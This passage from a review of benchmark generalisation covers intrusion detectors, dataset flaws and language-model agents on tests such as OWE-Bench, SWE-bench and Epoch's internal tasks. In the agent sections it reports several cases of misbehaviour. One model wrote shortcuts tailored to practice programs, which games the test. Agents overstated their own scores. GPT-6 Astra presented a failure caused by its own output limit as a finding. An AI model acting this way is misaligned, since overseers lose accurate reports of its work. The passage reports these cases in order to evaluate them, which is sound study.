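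Part of that correlation probably reflects differences between the datasets, since handwritten digits are easier both to classify and to reject than small photographs of many kinds of object. The correlation was weaker when Vaze and colleagues compared different network designs on a single dataset, ImageNet. It was 0.88 when the unknown classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were not. Within one family of networks, it was at least 0.99.

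Changing the training gives stronger evidence. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown, the ordinary softmax method had an AUC of 57.7%. After longer training and other standard improvements meant to raise ordinary accuracy, its AUC was 82.7%. Using the largest logit raised it slightly further, to 83.0%, above the 79.3% of the best specialised method. Once the researchers gave one leading specialised method the same improvements, it was almost indistinguishable from the simple one, so much of the apparent progress in open-set recognition may have come from better ordinary training. (Unequal tuning had the same effect in metric learning.)

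Rejection remained far from reliable, with the simple method reaching an AUC of 72.8% on the harder ImageNet test. Rejection was hard because the unknown classes resembled the known ones. Choosing more similar unknown classes lowered AUC by 5 to 6 points, while raising their number from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6. The openness formula of Scheirer and colleagues uses the number of classes but not their similarity, so it misses most of this difficulty. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) studies the worst cases, in which a network confidently accepts an unknown bird or aircraft because it closely resembles a known one.

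The relationship may not hold for network traffic. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) tests a system that recognises applications from their encrypted traffic, with three applications held back as unknowns. Rejecting traffic by distance worked much better than rejecting it by softmax probability. But the further apart the system placed the known applications, the worse it rejected the unknown ones, with a correlation of −0.88.

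A geometric explanation is that spreading the known classes out leaves fewer empty regions for an unknown application to fall into. This doesn't directly contradict Vaze and colleagues, who measured accuracy, not the distance between classes. Three held-back applications are also a small sample. Still, developers often raise accuracy by training a model to push classes apart, so they can't assume that a more accurate traffic classifier will be better at rejecting new applications.

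Base rates matter here too, because a rejection is a kind of alarm. If a system rejects 90% of unknown inputs and 5% of known ones, and one input in a thousand is unknown, fewer than 2% of the inputs it rejects will be unknown.

### Attacks that are missing from the training data

A detector that outputs only "attack" or "harmless" needs no separate label for a new class, but it can still miss a new kind of attack. To test for this, researchers leave one family of attacks out of training and measure recall on that family. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) did so for 16 families of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. Recall averaged 44% across the families, or 55% if each sample counts equally, and varied widely between families.

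Axelsson reports that detectors caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new to them, in tests run for DARPA in the late 1990s. Their false-alarm rates did not rise, but the harmless traffic in those tests had not changed in the way the attacks had, so those rates may have been too favourable.

People often describe such experiments as tests of "zero-day" detection. A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) reviews 20 years of documented cases and concludes that they depended on undisclosed flaws, not new behaviour. An intruder can enter through an unknown flaw and then copy files in a familiar way. A leave-one-family-out test measures how well a detector copes with new behaviour, so recall in the test could be lower or higher than recall on real zero-day attacks.

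The anomaly detectors that Sommer and Paxson discussed learn only from harmless traffic, so every attack belongs to a class unknown to them. This training also makes their performance depend heavily on the network.

### Five detectors on car networks

The electronic control units in a car exchange short messages over a shared network called the CAN bus. CAN has no built-in security, so someone who gains access can send false messages, for example about the car's speed. In *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026) tested five anomaly detectors on seven public datasets of CAN traffic.

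Three of the detectors look for injected messages. FlowNGram learns which sequences of message types normally occur, AssocRules learns which states of the car normally occur together, and MBA-OCSVM draws a boundary around the statistics of normal traffic. The researchers retrained each method on the harmless traffic of each dataset, mostly with default settings. The experiment therefore tests whether a method works on a new car after learning that car's normal traffic, which is easier than applying a detector trained on one car to another.

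One of their measures is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between a detector's yes-or-no answers and the truth. With $r$, $a$ and $\pi$ as before, and $q$ for the share of all events that the detector flags,

$$\text{MCC} = (r-a)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}$$

The score is 100% for a perfect detector and 0% for one whose answers are unrelated to the truth. By convention, a detector that flags everything also scores 0%.

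| Source of the traffic | FlowNGram | AssocRules | MBA-OCSVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo V40 (DAGA dataset) | 99.6% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| Hyundai Sonata (Car-Hacking) | 46.9% | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| Unnamed car (CrySyS) | 89.1% | 96.7% | 94.4% |
| Renault Clio (CIDv2) | 22.0% | 88.4% | 85.3% |
| Opel Astra (CIDv2) | 19.2% | 0.2% | 80.8% |
| Laboratory test bench (CIDv2) | 26.3% | 45.3% | 80.6% |
| Unnamed car on rollers (ROAD) | 11.6% | 27.0% | 93.3% |
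| Kia Soul (OTIDS) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.6% |

FlowNGram's MCC is 99.6% on the Volvo data, which its creators had used to test it, but 11.6% on ROAD and zero on the Kia data. The other two methods did best on the Hyundai data, which their creators had used.

Koltai and colleagues stress that no method is best on every dataset, but their results have a fairly clear pattern. MBA-OCSVM scores at least 77% on seven of the eight tests, while FlowNGram comes first only on its original dataset, Volvo, and last or joint last on six of the other seven. Someone who had seen only the Volvo results would have chosen the wrong method for nearly every other car.

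The Opel and the Renault allow a more controlled comparison because the attacks on both were the same. AssocRules had an F1 of 30% on the Opel and 89% on the Renault. The difference probably comes from the cars' normal traffic, though the dataset's creators made most of the attacks by editing recorded messages, which can make their timing unrealistic.

AssocRules did even worse on the Opel than the 30% suggests. Its balanced accuracy there was 50.01%, about what guessing would give, and its scores are consistent with flagging almost everything in a test where 18% of cases were attacks. On the Renault, its scores are consistent with a recall of 80% and no false alarms. On the Kia, it had an F1 of 80% but an MCC of zero, which is what it would get by flagging everything if two thirds of the test cases were attacks.

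These calculations also show that the methods were not all tested on the same mix of attacks and harmless cases. Some classified single messages, while others classified one-second windows, which count as attacks if they contain even one malicious message. On the Volvo data, the published scores imply that about 85% of the cases were attacks for AssocRules and 98% for MBA-OCSVM. MBA-OCSVM's F1 of 97.8% there is below the 99.1% that flagging every window would have scored. Its low MCC on the Volvo may be partly due to the choice of window, since so few harmless windows give a poor estimate of the false alarm rate.

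Performance also depended on the kind of attack. MBA-OCSVM had an average F1 of 94% on attacks that flood the network with messages, but 3% on attacks that replay old ones. None of the three methods exceeded 14% on attacks that silence a control unit.

The other two detectors, CANet and CANShield, are neural networks for subtler attacks that change the contents of messages. They learn to reconstruct normal signals and raise an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. Both did well on SynCAN, a synthetic dataset, and worse on real cars:

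| | SynCAN (synthetic) | ROAD | CrySyS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANet, MCC | 85.9% | 17.2% | 27.0% |
| CANShield, MCC | 83.7% | 50.2% | 11.8% |

Because the default settings might have caused the poor results, Koltai and colleagues searched for better ones on the two real datasets and described the improvements as minor. This is true of CANet, whose F1 stayed below 9% on ROAD and below 7% on CrySyS. CANShield gained more, reaching an MCC of 68% on ROAD and 20% on CrySyS, though both are well below its score on SynCAN. The search makes poor tuning a less likely explanation but was too small to rule it out, with 12 combinations reported for CANet on each dataset and six for CANShield.

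CANet's F1 was lower in the search than in the main comparison, where it was 16% on ROAD and 31% on CrySyS. For the main comparison, the researchers picked the alarm threshold that gave the highest F1. A carmaker could do that only with labelled attacks from the car in question, so the neural detectors' scores in the main comparison are probably somewhat higher than a carmaker would get.

### From one industrial network to two others

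In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) ran a harder test by moving trained detectors to new networks. They trained a decision tree and three small neural networks on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of traffic from industrial and household devices. They then tested the models without retraining on Gotham, which covers 104 devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which comes from an industrial test bed.

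The datasets record different features, so the researchers kept only those they could compare: the type of port at each end of a connection, the protocol, and four TCP flags, which mark events such as the start or end of a connection. (A port is a number that tells a computer which program a message is for.) These features allow at most 4 × 4 × 4 × 16 = 1,024 different inputs. Each model is in effect a table with one answer for each input, which helps explain why all four had an F1 of 0.97 when tested on the dataset they were trained on. The tree and one of the networks disagreed on only 5 of 59,893 test cases.

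On the new networks, F1 fell to between 0.18 and 0.28 on Gotham and between 0.09 and 0.13 on WUSTL. The false-alarm rates in the table follow from the published accuracy and recall.

| | Gotham: recall | Gotham: false alarms | Gotham: F1 | WUSTL: recall | WUSTL: false alarms | WUSTL: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 57% | 57% | 0.18 | 98% | 99% | 0.13 |
| Plain network | 58% | 36% | 0.25 | 74% | 99% | 0.10 |
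| Convolutional network | 46% | 39% | 0.19 | 73% | 98% | 0.10 |
| LSTM | 61% | 34% | 0.28 | 67% | 99% | 0.09 |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 0.19 | 100% | 100% | 0.14 |

On WUSTL, every model did worse than flagging every flow. The three neural networks were more likely to flag a harmless flow than an attack, so reversing their outputs would have improved their results. On Gotham, the tree did no better than guessing, while the plain network and the LSTM could still distinguish attacks from harmless traffic to some extent.

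Attacks made up half of the home test cases but only 10.6% of those in Gotham and 7.3% in WUSTL, so F1 would have fallen slightly anyway. If the tree had kept its home recall and false-alarm rate, its F1 would have been about 0.95 on Gotham and 0.93 on WUSTL. Nearly all of the fall in F1 came from the models performing worse on the new traffic.

#### The port shortcut

Hakim and colleagues replaced port numbers with four broad categories, including "no port", to stop the models from recognising simulated attacks by their port numbers. The models then relied on the categories instead. In both models examined, the five most important features were all port categories, and together they accounted for 83% of total feature importance in the tree and 73% in the plain network.

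The tree's most important feature was the absence of a destination port. The port was missing from 40.5% of attack traffic in the original dataset, but from only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL. A shortcut can therefore remain even after developers make a feature coarser.

The researchers consider this enough to explain the collapse, but it doesn't explain the WUSTL results. The tree's recall there was 98%, and it would have been lower if the attacks had lacked their usual sign. The tree failed because it also flagged 99% of harmless traffic. Explaining that would require knowing which port categories are common in harmless traffic on each network.

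Missing features are another possible cause. The WUSTL data contain no TCP flags, so the researchers filled all four flag features with zeros. This may have produced combinations of inputs that were rare in the training data or meant something different there. WUSTL also summarises whole connections, while the other two datasets record single packets. Hakim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the zeros from the other differences. They could do so by removing the flags from all three datasets and retraining the models.

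#### A reversal that depends on the sample

Hakim and colleagues also report that the choice of test sample can change which network looks harder. Every model had a higher F1 on WUSTL than on Gotham in samples they describe as balanced, but the order reversed for every model in samples with the natural share of attacks.

The balanced samples were not balanced, however. If $A$ is accuracy and $P$ is precision, the share of attacks in a test is

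$$\pi = \frac{1-A}{1 - 2r + r/P}$$

For the tree on the "balanced" Gotham sample, accuracy is $A = 0.441$, recall is $r = 0.563$ and precision is $P = 0.101$, which implies that 10% of the sample is attacks. The other three models' results imply the same share, and all four models' results imply 37% for WUSTL. Flagging everything as an attack would give an F1 score of 0.19 on Gotham and 0.54 on WUSTL, so the higher scores on WUSTL mostly reflect its larger share of attacks.

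If the traffic were truly half attacks and half normal, the recall and false-alarm rates in the table above would give two of the models a higher F1 score on Gotham and two a higher score on WUSTL. Balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the mix, is lower on WUSTL for all four. The experiment shows that F1 scores from samples with different base rates aren't comparable, but it doesn't show that changing the sample changes which network is harder.

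#### Retraining on local data

Labelled data from the new network helped some models. The researchers set aside half of the Gotham sample for testing and used parts of the other half for retraining.

| | F1 before retraining | With 2,961 local cases | With 14,805 local cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.17 | No improvement | 0.64 |
| LSTM | About 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Plain network | 0.26 | Little change | 0.29 |
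| Convolutional network | About 0.19 | No improvement | No improvement |

The tree's result isn't directly comparable with the others because the tree was trained from scratch on the original data plus the local cases, whereas the neural networks continued training on the local cases alone, for five passes at a low learning rate. The convolutional network might have improved with a different procedure. Even the best result, 0.64, is far below the 0.97 achieved on the original data, and it required nearly 15,000 labelled cases. A factory that has seen few attacks would struggle to collect the attack examples.

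### Flaws in the datasets

Shortcuts such as the port numbers often come from the way researchers collect intrusion data. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) reviews 89 public datasets. Real traffic contains private information and is hard to label, so most datasets come from laboratory networks with simulated attacks. These networks are simpler than real ones, and some of the simulated attacks would have failed. Networks also differ so much that the same attack can leave different traces on each, and traffic that is suspicious on one network may be normal on another.

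CIC-IDS2017, one of the most popular datasets, has known faults. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) lists labelling errors, poor documentation and an artificial separation in time between harmless and malicious traffic, and reports the same faults in the dataset's successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) reports that the tool used to extract CIC-IDS2017's features also misinterpreted TCP, the protocol that carries most internet connections, so other datasets made with that tool may contain similar errors.

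Researchers have released corrected versions of intrusion detection datasets, but corrections can't add attacks that nobody recorded. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) removed duplicates and conflicting labels from one corrected version, which left 1.4 million harmless flows and only 104 attacks on websites, 32 of them in the test set. A detector that caught 29 of those 32 would have a recall of 91%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 76% to 97%.

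*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) found that 25.6 million of the 46.8 million rows in another dataset repeated an earlier row, so a random split is likely to put copies of the same row in both the training and test data. More than half a million distinct sets of feature values appeared under more than one label. Most of these sets were labeled as different kinds of attack, but 905 were labeled as both attacks and harmless traffic. No model that sees only those features can label all such rows correctly.

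Datasets can also be too different to compare in detail. The attack categories in UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 hardly overlap, so *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) could test transfer between them only for detecting attacks, not for identifying their type.

In the Car-Hacking dataset, probably the most widely used source of CAN traffic, the car was standing still when researchers recorded the attacks but moving when they recorded normal traffic. Koltai and colleagues warn that a model can learn such recording conditions instead of the signs of an attack. They had also planned to include a sixth detector in their comparison, but when they recalculated its published results, they found that its creators had apparently swapped the counts of correctly flagged attacks and correctly passed harmless messages, which inflated its scores. The creators confirmed the inconsistency,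 but by then other researchers had widely cited their paper.

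## Language models and agents

The systems in the earlier sections learned from datasets that researchers could search. A large language model learns to predict text and can then answer questions or write programs. It trains on much of the public internet, and its developer rarely publishes the full list of sources, so outsiders often can't tell whether a test question is new to the model. An agent, which is a language model that runs commands and reads the results in a loop, adds another difficulty because it can tune its own work to whatever tests it has.

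### What counts as new to the model

A researcher who trains an X-ray model on scans from two hospitals can test it on scans from a third and call the test out-of-distribution. Researchers often can't separate a language model's test data from its training data this clearly. The training text may include Kenyan judgments, textbooks and student forums, so even unusual-looking questions about Kenyan land law may resemble it. A routine request that depends on a company's private files can be much less similar to the training text.

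Researchers can keep test material out of a model's training data by building the test from text written after the developer stopped collecting that data. This works like a temporal split, but the test goes out of date quickly because the next model will have a later cut-off.

Contamination occurs when the training data contain test items or close copies of them. It raises scores just as duplicate rows across a train-test split do, but its effect is harder to estimate. A search for exact copies misses paraphrases and translations, and a model may have been trained on a question without memorizing the answer.

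Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe contamination as pervasive and cite documented cases in GPT-4 and Llama 2. They also model how much a test item helps to tell the leading models apart:

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)\,(1 - z)$$

Here $\theta$ is the item's difficulty, $c$ is the ability of the leading models, and $z$ is the item's exposure to developers or training data, on a scale from 0 to 1. The function $\phi$ peaks when difficulty matches ability, since an item that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, can't distinguish between them. An item of ideal difficulty with $z = 0.5$ is worth half as much as an unexposed one.

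Esposito and Zhang expect easy items to leak most, because they circulate widely, while specialists write hard ones under controlled conditions. That is plausible for exam questions but less so for software. SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability, consists of 500 problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. The projects' fixes are public, so the solution to a hard problem may be in a model's training data.

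### Prompt format as preprocessing

The tester must turn each test question into a prompt, which is the counterpart of preprocessing a table. The tester decides whether to write "Question:" or "QUESTION -", whether to label the options A to D or 1 to 4, and how many worked examples to put first, none of which changes the question's meaning.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only details of prompt formatting, such as capital letters, separators and spacing. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by 76 percentage points between formats. The median difference between the best and worst formats was about 7.5 points, which is larger than many of the leads that separate models on leaderboards. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples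 and training to follow instructions.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity came from crude answer scoring. Many tests check for an exact string or compare the probabilities the model gives to each option's letter. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions, and the scorer accepts only replies that begin with the right letter. If a change of format makes the model write "The answer is B" instead of "B" in 40% of cases, its score falls from 80% to 48%, even though it knows the same answers.

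Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and had another language model judge whether each reply matched the correct answer in meaning. Scores then varied much less between templates, and the order of the models was more consistent. This is good evidence that the largest swings exaggerate how much format affects what a model can work out. The swings still matter to some users. A program that expects a single letter will fail if it receives "The answer is B", even though a person would understand it, so strict scoring is the right way to test a model for that use.

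For agents, information in the prompt about working conditions can matter more than the prompt's layout. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours to design an aircraft instead of four. Its score rose by 14.3 points out of 100, even though 38 of the 48 runs with the eight-hour limit finished within four hours. The model had paced its work to fit the stated limit. Another model, GLM-5.3, worked for about as long and scored about the same whether it was told eight hours or sixteen. Other instructions, such as to research earlier work before starting, changed what agents did but not their scores.

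### OWE-Bench

OWE-Bench measures how well an agent's work holds up on cases the agent has not seen. It comes from Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data and tests for AI developers. Its 26 tasks cover software, physical engineering, machine learning and scientific computing. They include speeding up a database, designing concrete buildings and locating a sequence of earthquakes.

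The agent receives a starting solution, documentation and some material to test against, and has between 4 and 18 hours. A separate program then scores its final submission on hidden cases. If $r$ is the submission's raw result, $b$ the result of the starting solution and $c$ an estimate of the best attainable result, the score is

$$\max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{r-b}{c-b}\right)\right)$$

An agent scores 0% if it improves nothing and 100% if it reaches the estimated ceiling. Some ceilings are exact answers and others are engineering estimates, so a score of 50% doesn't mean the agent achieved half of what a human engineer could.

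Cole and colleagues gave 14 models eight attempts at every task. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average, 54.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 44.2%, and the lowest average was 1.1%.

On 21 of the tasks, they could also score each submission on the provided cases with the same formula. Submissions averaged about 43% on the provided cases and 26% on the hidden ones. Cole and colleagues call the difference of 17.6 points the deployment gap. The hidden cases are still part of a test, and many are simulations, so the difference between provided and hidden cases is a stand-in for the loss in real use. Its size depended heavily on the task:

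| How the hidden cases relate to the provided ones | Tasks | Average gap | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way | 9 | 10.6 points | 0.0 to 54.3 |
| Similar, but the provided cases come with answers | 4 | 20.9 points | 10.3 to 34.9 |
| New machines or new regions | 2 | 68.4 points | 66.9 to 69.9 |
| Different by design in other ways | 6 | 9.0 points | −2.6 to 22.8 |

The two largest gaps come from deliberate distribution shifts. In one task, the agent has to use vibration recordings to extract features that reveal faulty bearings in machines it has no data from. Every submission had a perfect score on the provided data, but the average on the new machines was 33%. In the other, the agent fills in parts of satellite images hidden by clouds, and the test uses images of new regions. Without these two tasks, the average gap is 12.3 points.

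The gap in the first row of the table can't be due to a planned shift, since the hidden cases there resemble the provided ones. Two software tasks account for more than four fifths of that row's total, and the other seven have an average gap of only 2.2 points. One of the two tasks was to speed up MicroPython, a version of the Python programming language for small devices. GPT-6.1 Sol found shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of improving the core of the interpreter, and it measured its progress on the same programs. This is the same problem as in the tuning loop, except that the agent does the tuning instead of a developer.

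In the last row, the test's designers made the hidden cases different, yet the average gap is slightly smaller than in the first row. On two of those six tasks, submissions did a little better on the hidden cases. One possible reason is that a faster way of calculating something can work on almost any input.

Some of the gap may also be due to the hidden cases being harder. On the concrete-building task, six models' designs lost more on the hidden buildings than the best-known designs did. About half of that extra loss was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set.

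Gemini 4 Argon scored 35 points lower on hidden cases than on the cases provided to agents, the largest gap of any model. The gaps for the other 13 models ranged from 10 to 22 points. In a task that involved reconstructing machine parts from drawings, Argon's best attempt rebuilt two example parts perfectly but scored 14% and zero on two hidden parts of the same kinds. The models ranked in mostly the same order on provided and hidden cases, but Argon would have ranked fifth instead of eighth if the benchmark had used only the provided cases.

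### Agents' forecasts and checks

An engineer who knows that a design will do worse in use can allow for it. To test whether agents can predict such a drop, Cole and colleagues had each model read the log of its own run and forecast its scores on the provided and hidden cases. They told the models how the two sets differed and asked for the main risk. The predicted gap averaged 5.5 points, less than a third of the actual gap.

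All 14 models overestimated their hidden scores, by 21 points on average. Their 80% confidence intervals contained the true score only 55% of the time, and nearly all the intervals that missed were too high. On the bearing and satellite tasks, where the instructions called for work on new machines or regions, the models predicted a larger gap than usual, 15 to 18 points, but the actual gap was 67 to 70. The models made these forecasts after the run and without tools, so an agent that forecast its score while still working might do better or worse.

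The provided cases were more useful for choosing between attempts, because an agent could often use them to tell which version was better without knowing how good either one was. Submitting whichever of eight attempts scored best on the provided cases raised the average hidden score from 25.8% to 32.2%. Always choosing the attempt with the best hidden score would have given 38.0%.

Agents estimated their own score in 89% of runs, so a lack of checking doesn't explain their overconfidence. These estimates were 25 points too high on average. In half of the runs, agents named a risk that the work would not carry over to new cases, but their later forecasts for those runs were as inflated as the rest.

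Cole and colleagues then tested whether more checking would help. They took 192 finished submissions on two tasks and gave a new run of the same model one more hour to improve each of them. They did this twice per submission, once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to compare each change with the original on the provided cases and keep the original if nothing was better.

The second instruction led agents to resubmit the original unchanged more often, in 18% of runs compared with 3% under the neutral instruction. But the average hidden score was almost identical (difference −0.1 points, 95% confidence interval −1.8 to 1.7). In 80 of the 92 runs that made a submission worse, the provided score stayed level or rose, so the agent could not have detected the decline from the check. The experiment covers two tasks and two models, and the new runs started without the earlier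 run's notes, but the result is precise enough to rule out a large benefit in this setting.

Checks can still help. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote programs that reconstruct parts and compare each result with the drawing or scan. When the researchers disabled the comparison, scores fell by 26 points on hidden parts and by 47 on provided ones. Because the comparison raised scores more on provided parts, it also widened the gap between provided and hidden parts.

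In five of seven failure analyses, the main fault was that the agent had not tested on cases like the hidden ones. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, never tried its data-storage system on an unusually large first batch at full size. A seventh of all attempts at software tasks passed every provided check but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

The setting of a test can mislead an agent, just as its cases can. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrote one layer of an image model to run faster on a graphics processor. The new layer was much faster when timed alone, but it slowed the whole program when used inside the full model.

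The isolated test had loaded the layer's inputs from main memory each time. In the full model, the preceding layer has just produced those inputs, so they are already in the processor's fast cache. The original layer benefited from this, and the new layer's way of reading memory no longer gave it an advantage. Code that reads slightly beyond its own memory can also run without trouble in an isolated test but crash in the full program. Zeng and colleagues therefore accept a change only after testing it inside the complete model. With this approach, all ten language models they tried ran faster than the standard unoptimised versions.

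### How the choice of tasks affects OWE-Bench

Mercor's reviewers filtered the tasks for difficulty. They rejected a task in its current form if a leading agent's average score over three attempts got two thirds of the way from the starting solution's score to the ceiling. About 400 tasks passed the automated checks, and 26 became part of the benchmark. The benchmark's low scores are therefore partly a result of how the reviewers chose the tasks, and Cole and colleagues say the scores don't describe typical engineering work.

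The filter may also have widened the gap, because it keeps tasks where agents do well on the provided cases and badly on the hidden ones but removes tasks where they do well on both. The 17.6-point gap could therefore be larger than the average gap for engineering tasks in general, although the comparison between kinds of task is less susceptible to this problem.

The filter could also have affected the ranking. The reviewers used GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 to set the difficulty, which put those four models at a disadvantage against models that were not used. The leader, Fable 5.2, was not one of the four.

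Mercor has a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI developers need difficult, expert-written tests with hidden cases. It has released the tasks and the complete records of the runs, so other researchers can check the scores and repeat the analysis. However, they can't use those files alone to recover the tasks that the filter removed.

### Patches that pass the tests

In OWE-Bench, the cases change and the scoring rule stays the same. A benchmark can also mislead when its cases are realistic but its scoring rule differs from the one users apply. On SWE-bench Verified, a model writes a patch (a set of changes to a program's code), and an automated grader runs the project's tests on it. In a real project, a maintainer would also read the patch and decide whether to merge it into the program.

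In the notation of the first section, the inputs $x$ are the same and the loss $\ell$ is different. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures the effect of this difference. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models without being told who had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests and 31 had failed.

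Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these patches. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points lower than the automated scores, and the unadjusted rates were 35 points lower.

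The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% is based on 47 patches, which gives it a standard error of about 7 points. METR's confidence intervals do not include this error. If the true figure were 61% or 75%, an acceptance rate of 34% would be adjusted to 56% or 45%. Errors of this size would change the gap but not remove it.

Some rejections were about style, such as code that was too long or did not follow the project's conventions. In more serious cases, maintainers found patches that had passed every test but did not solve the reported problem, or that broke another part of the program. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Claude models.

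METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable patches. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. But the maintainers ignored the usual requirement to include new tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, so these figures can't be applied to the models of late 2026.

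Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write the tests in a patch to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR looked for such cases among the failed patches and found one in 27 problems. The sample is small, but it suggests that in these three projects the grader accepted bad patches much more often than it rejected good ones.

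### Tasks from Epoch AI's staff

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, graded models as it would grade its employees instead of choosing an artificial scoring rule. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work in its October 2026 round, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff scored each result against a list of requirements. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

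Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. This figure may overstate how much of the work was done, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and a person would have had to find and repair the faults in every result.

GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who checked only whether the report had a clear main finding would have missed the mistake.

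Models generally did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. For example, Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and had many examples to follow, but it produced a crowded chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

Epoch ran another round in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models met the standard for contractors on one, the analysis of a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so the index did not predict the 17-point difference on this work.

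The tasks come from one small organisation and leave out some of the models' successes. Epoch removed a basic charting task from the October set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. The result "no task met the standard" therefore covers only the tasks left after Epoch removed one that AI could do.

### When a person supplies the information

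Most people use a language model by talking to it, so its performance also depends on what they tell it and what they do with its answer. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collect 28 cases in which systems with good benchmark results were of limited use, and argue that tests should measure how much a system changes what a person can do. They chose cases that illustrate the problem, so the collection doesn't show how common it is.

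A randomised trial gives stronger evidence. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had written. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use any source they normally would, such as a search engine.

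| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either question. The medical facts of each case were the same in both rows of the table, but when the chatbot was tested alone it read a doctor's complete account, while in the trial it read whatever the participant typed. Many participants left out important details. In some conversations the chatbot suggested a relevant condition, but the participant did not include it in the final answer.

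A test of medical knowledge would not have revealed the problem, because it arose when people interacted with the chatbots. However, the participants were acting out invented cases, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or read the replies more closely.

The three models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Current models are far more capable and may ask better questions, so the trial doesn't show how large the loss is today. Its method is still the right way to measure that, since a higher score on complete written cases would not show whether the loss has shrunk.

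### Large gaps and rapid gains

Models in late 2026 fall well short of their benchmark scores on some kinds of work, but they are improving very quickly. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes a task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

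Accepted work shows gains too. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes that developers merged into the public code of OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of the days they worked, contributors produced more than an experienced programmer could in 24 hours without AI. Language models made these time estimates, and people were working alongside the AI. But the project had merged every change, and many of the patches in METR's study failed at that step.

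On OWE-Bench's hidden cases, Fable 5.1 averaged 29.1% and Fable 5.2, released about two months later, averaged 54.6%, though the difficulty filter probably exaggerates the difference. The three strongest models averaged about 64% on the provided cases and 48% on the hidden ones. This 16-point gap is close to the average for all 14 models, but the top three lost a quarter of their provided-case score, compared with two fifths for the models as a whole.

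## When benchmark rankings survive a change of data

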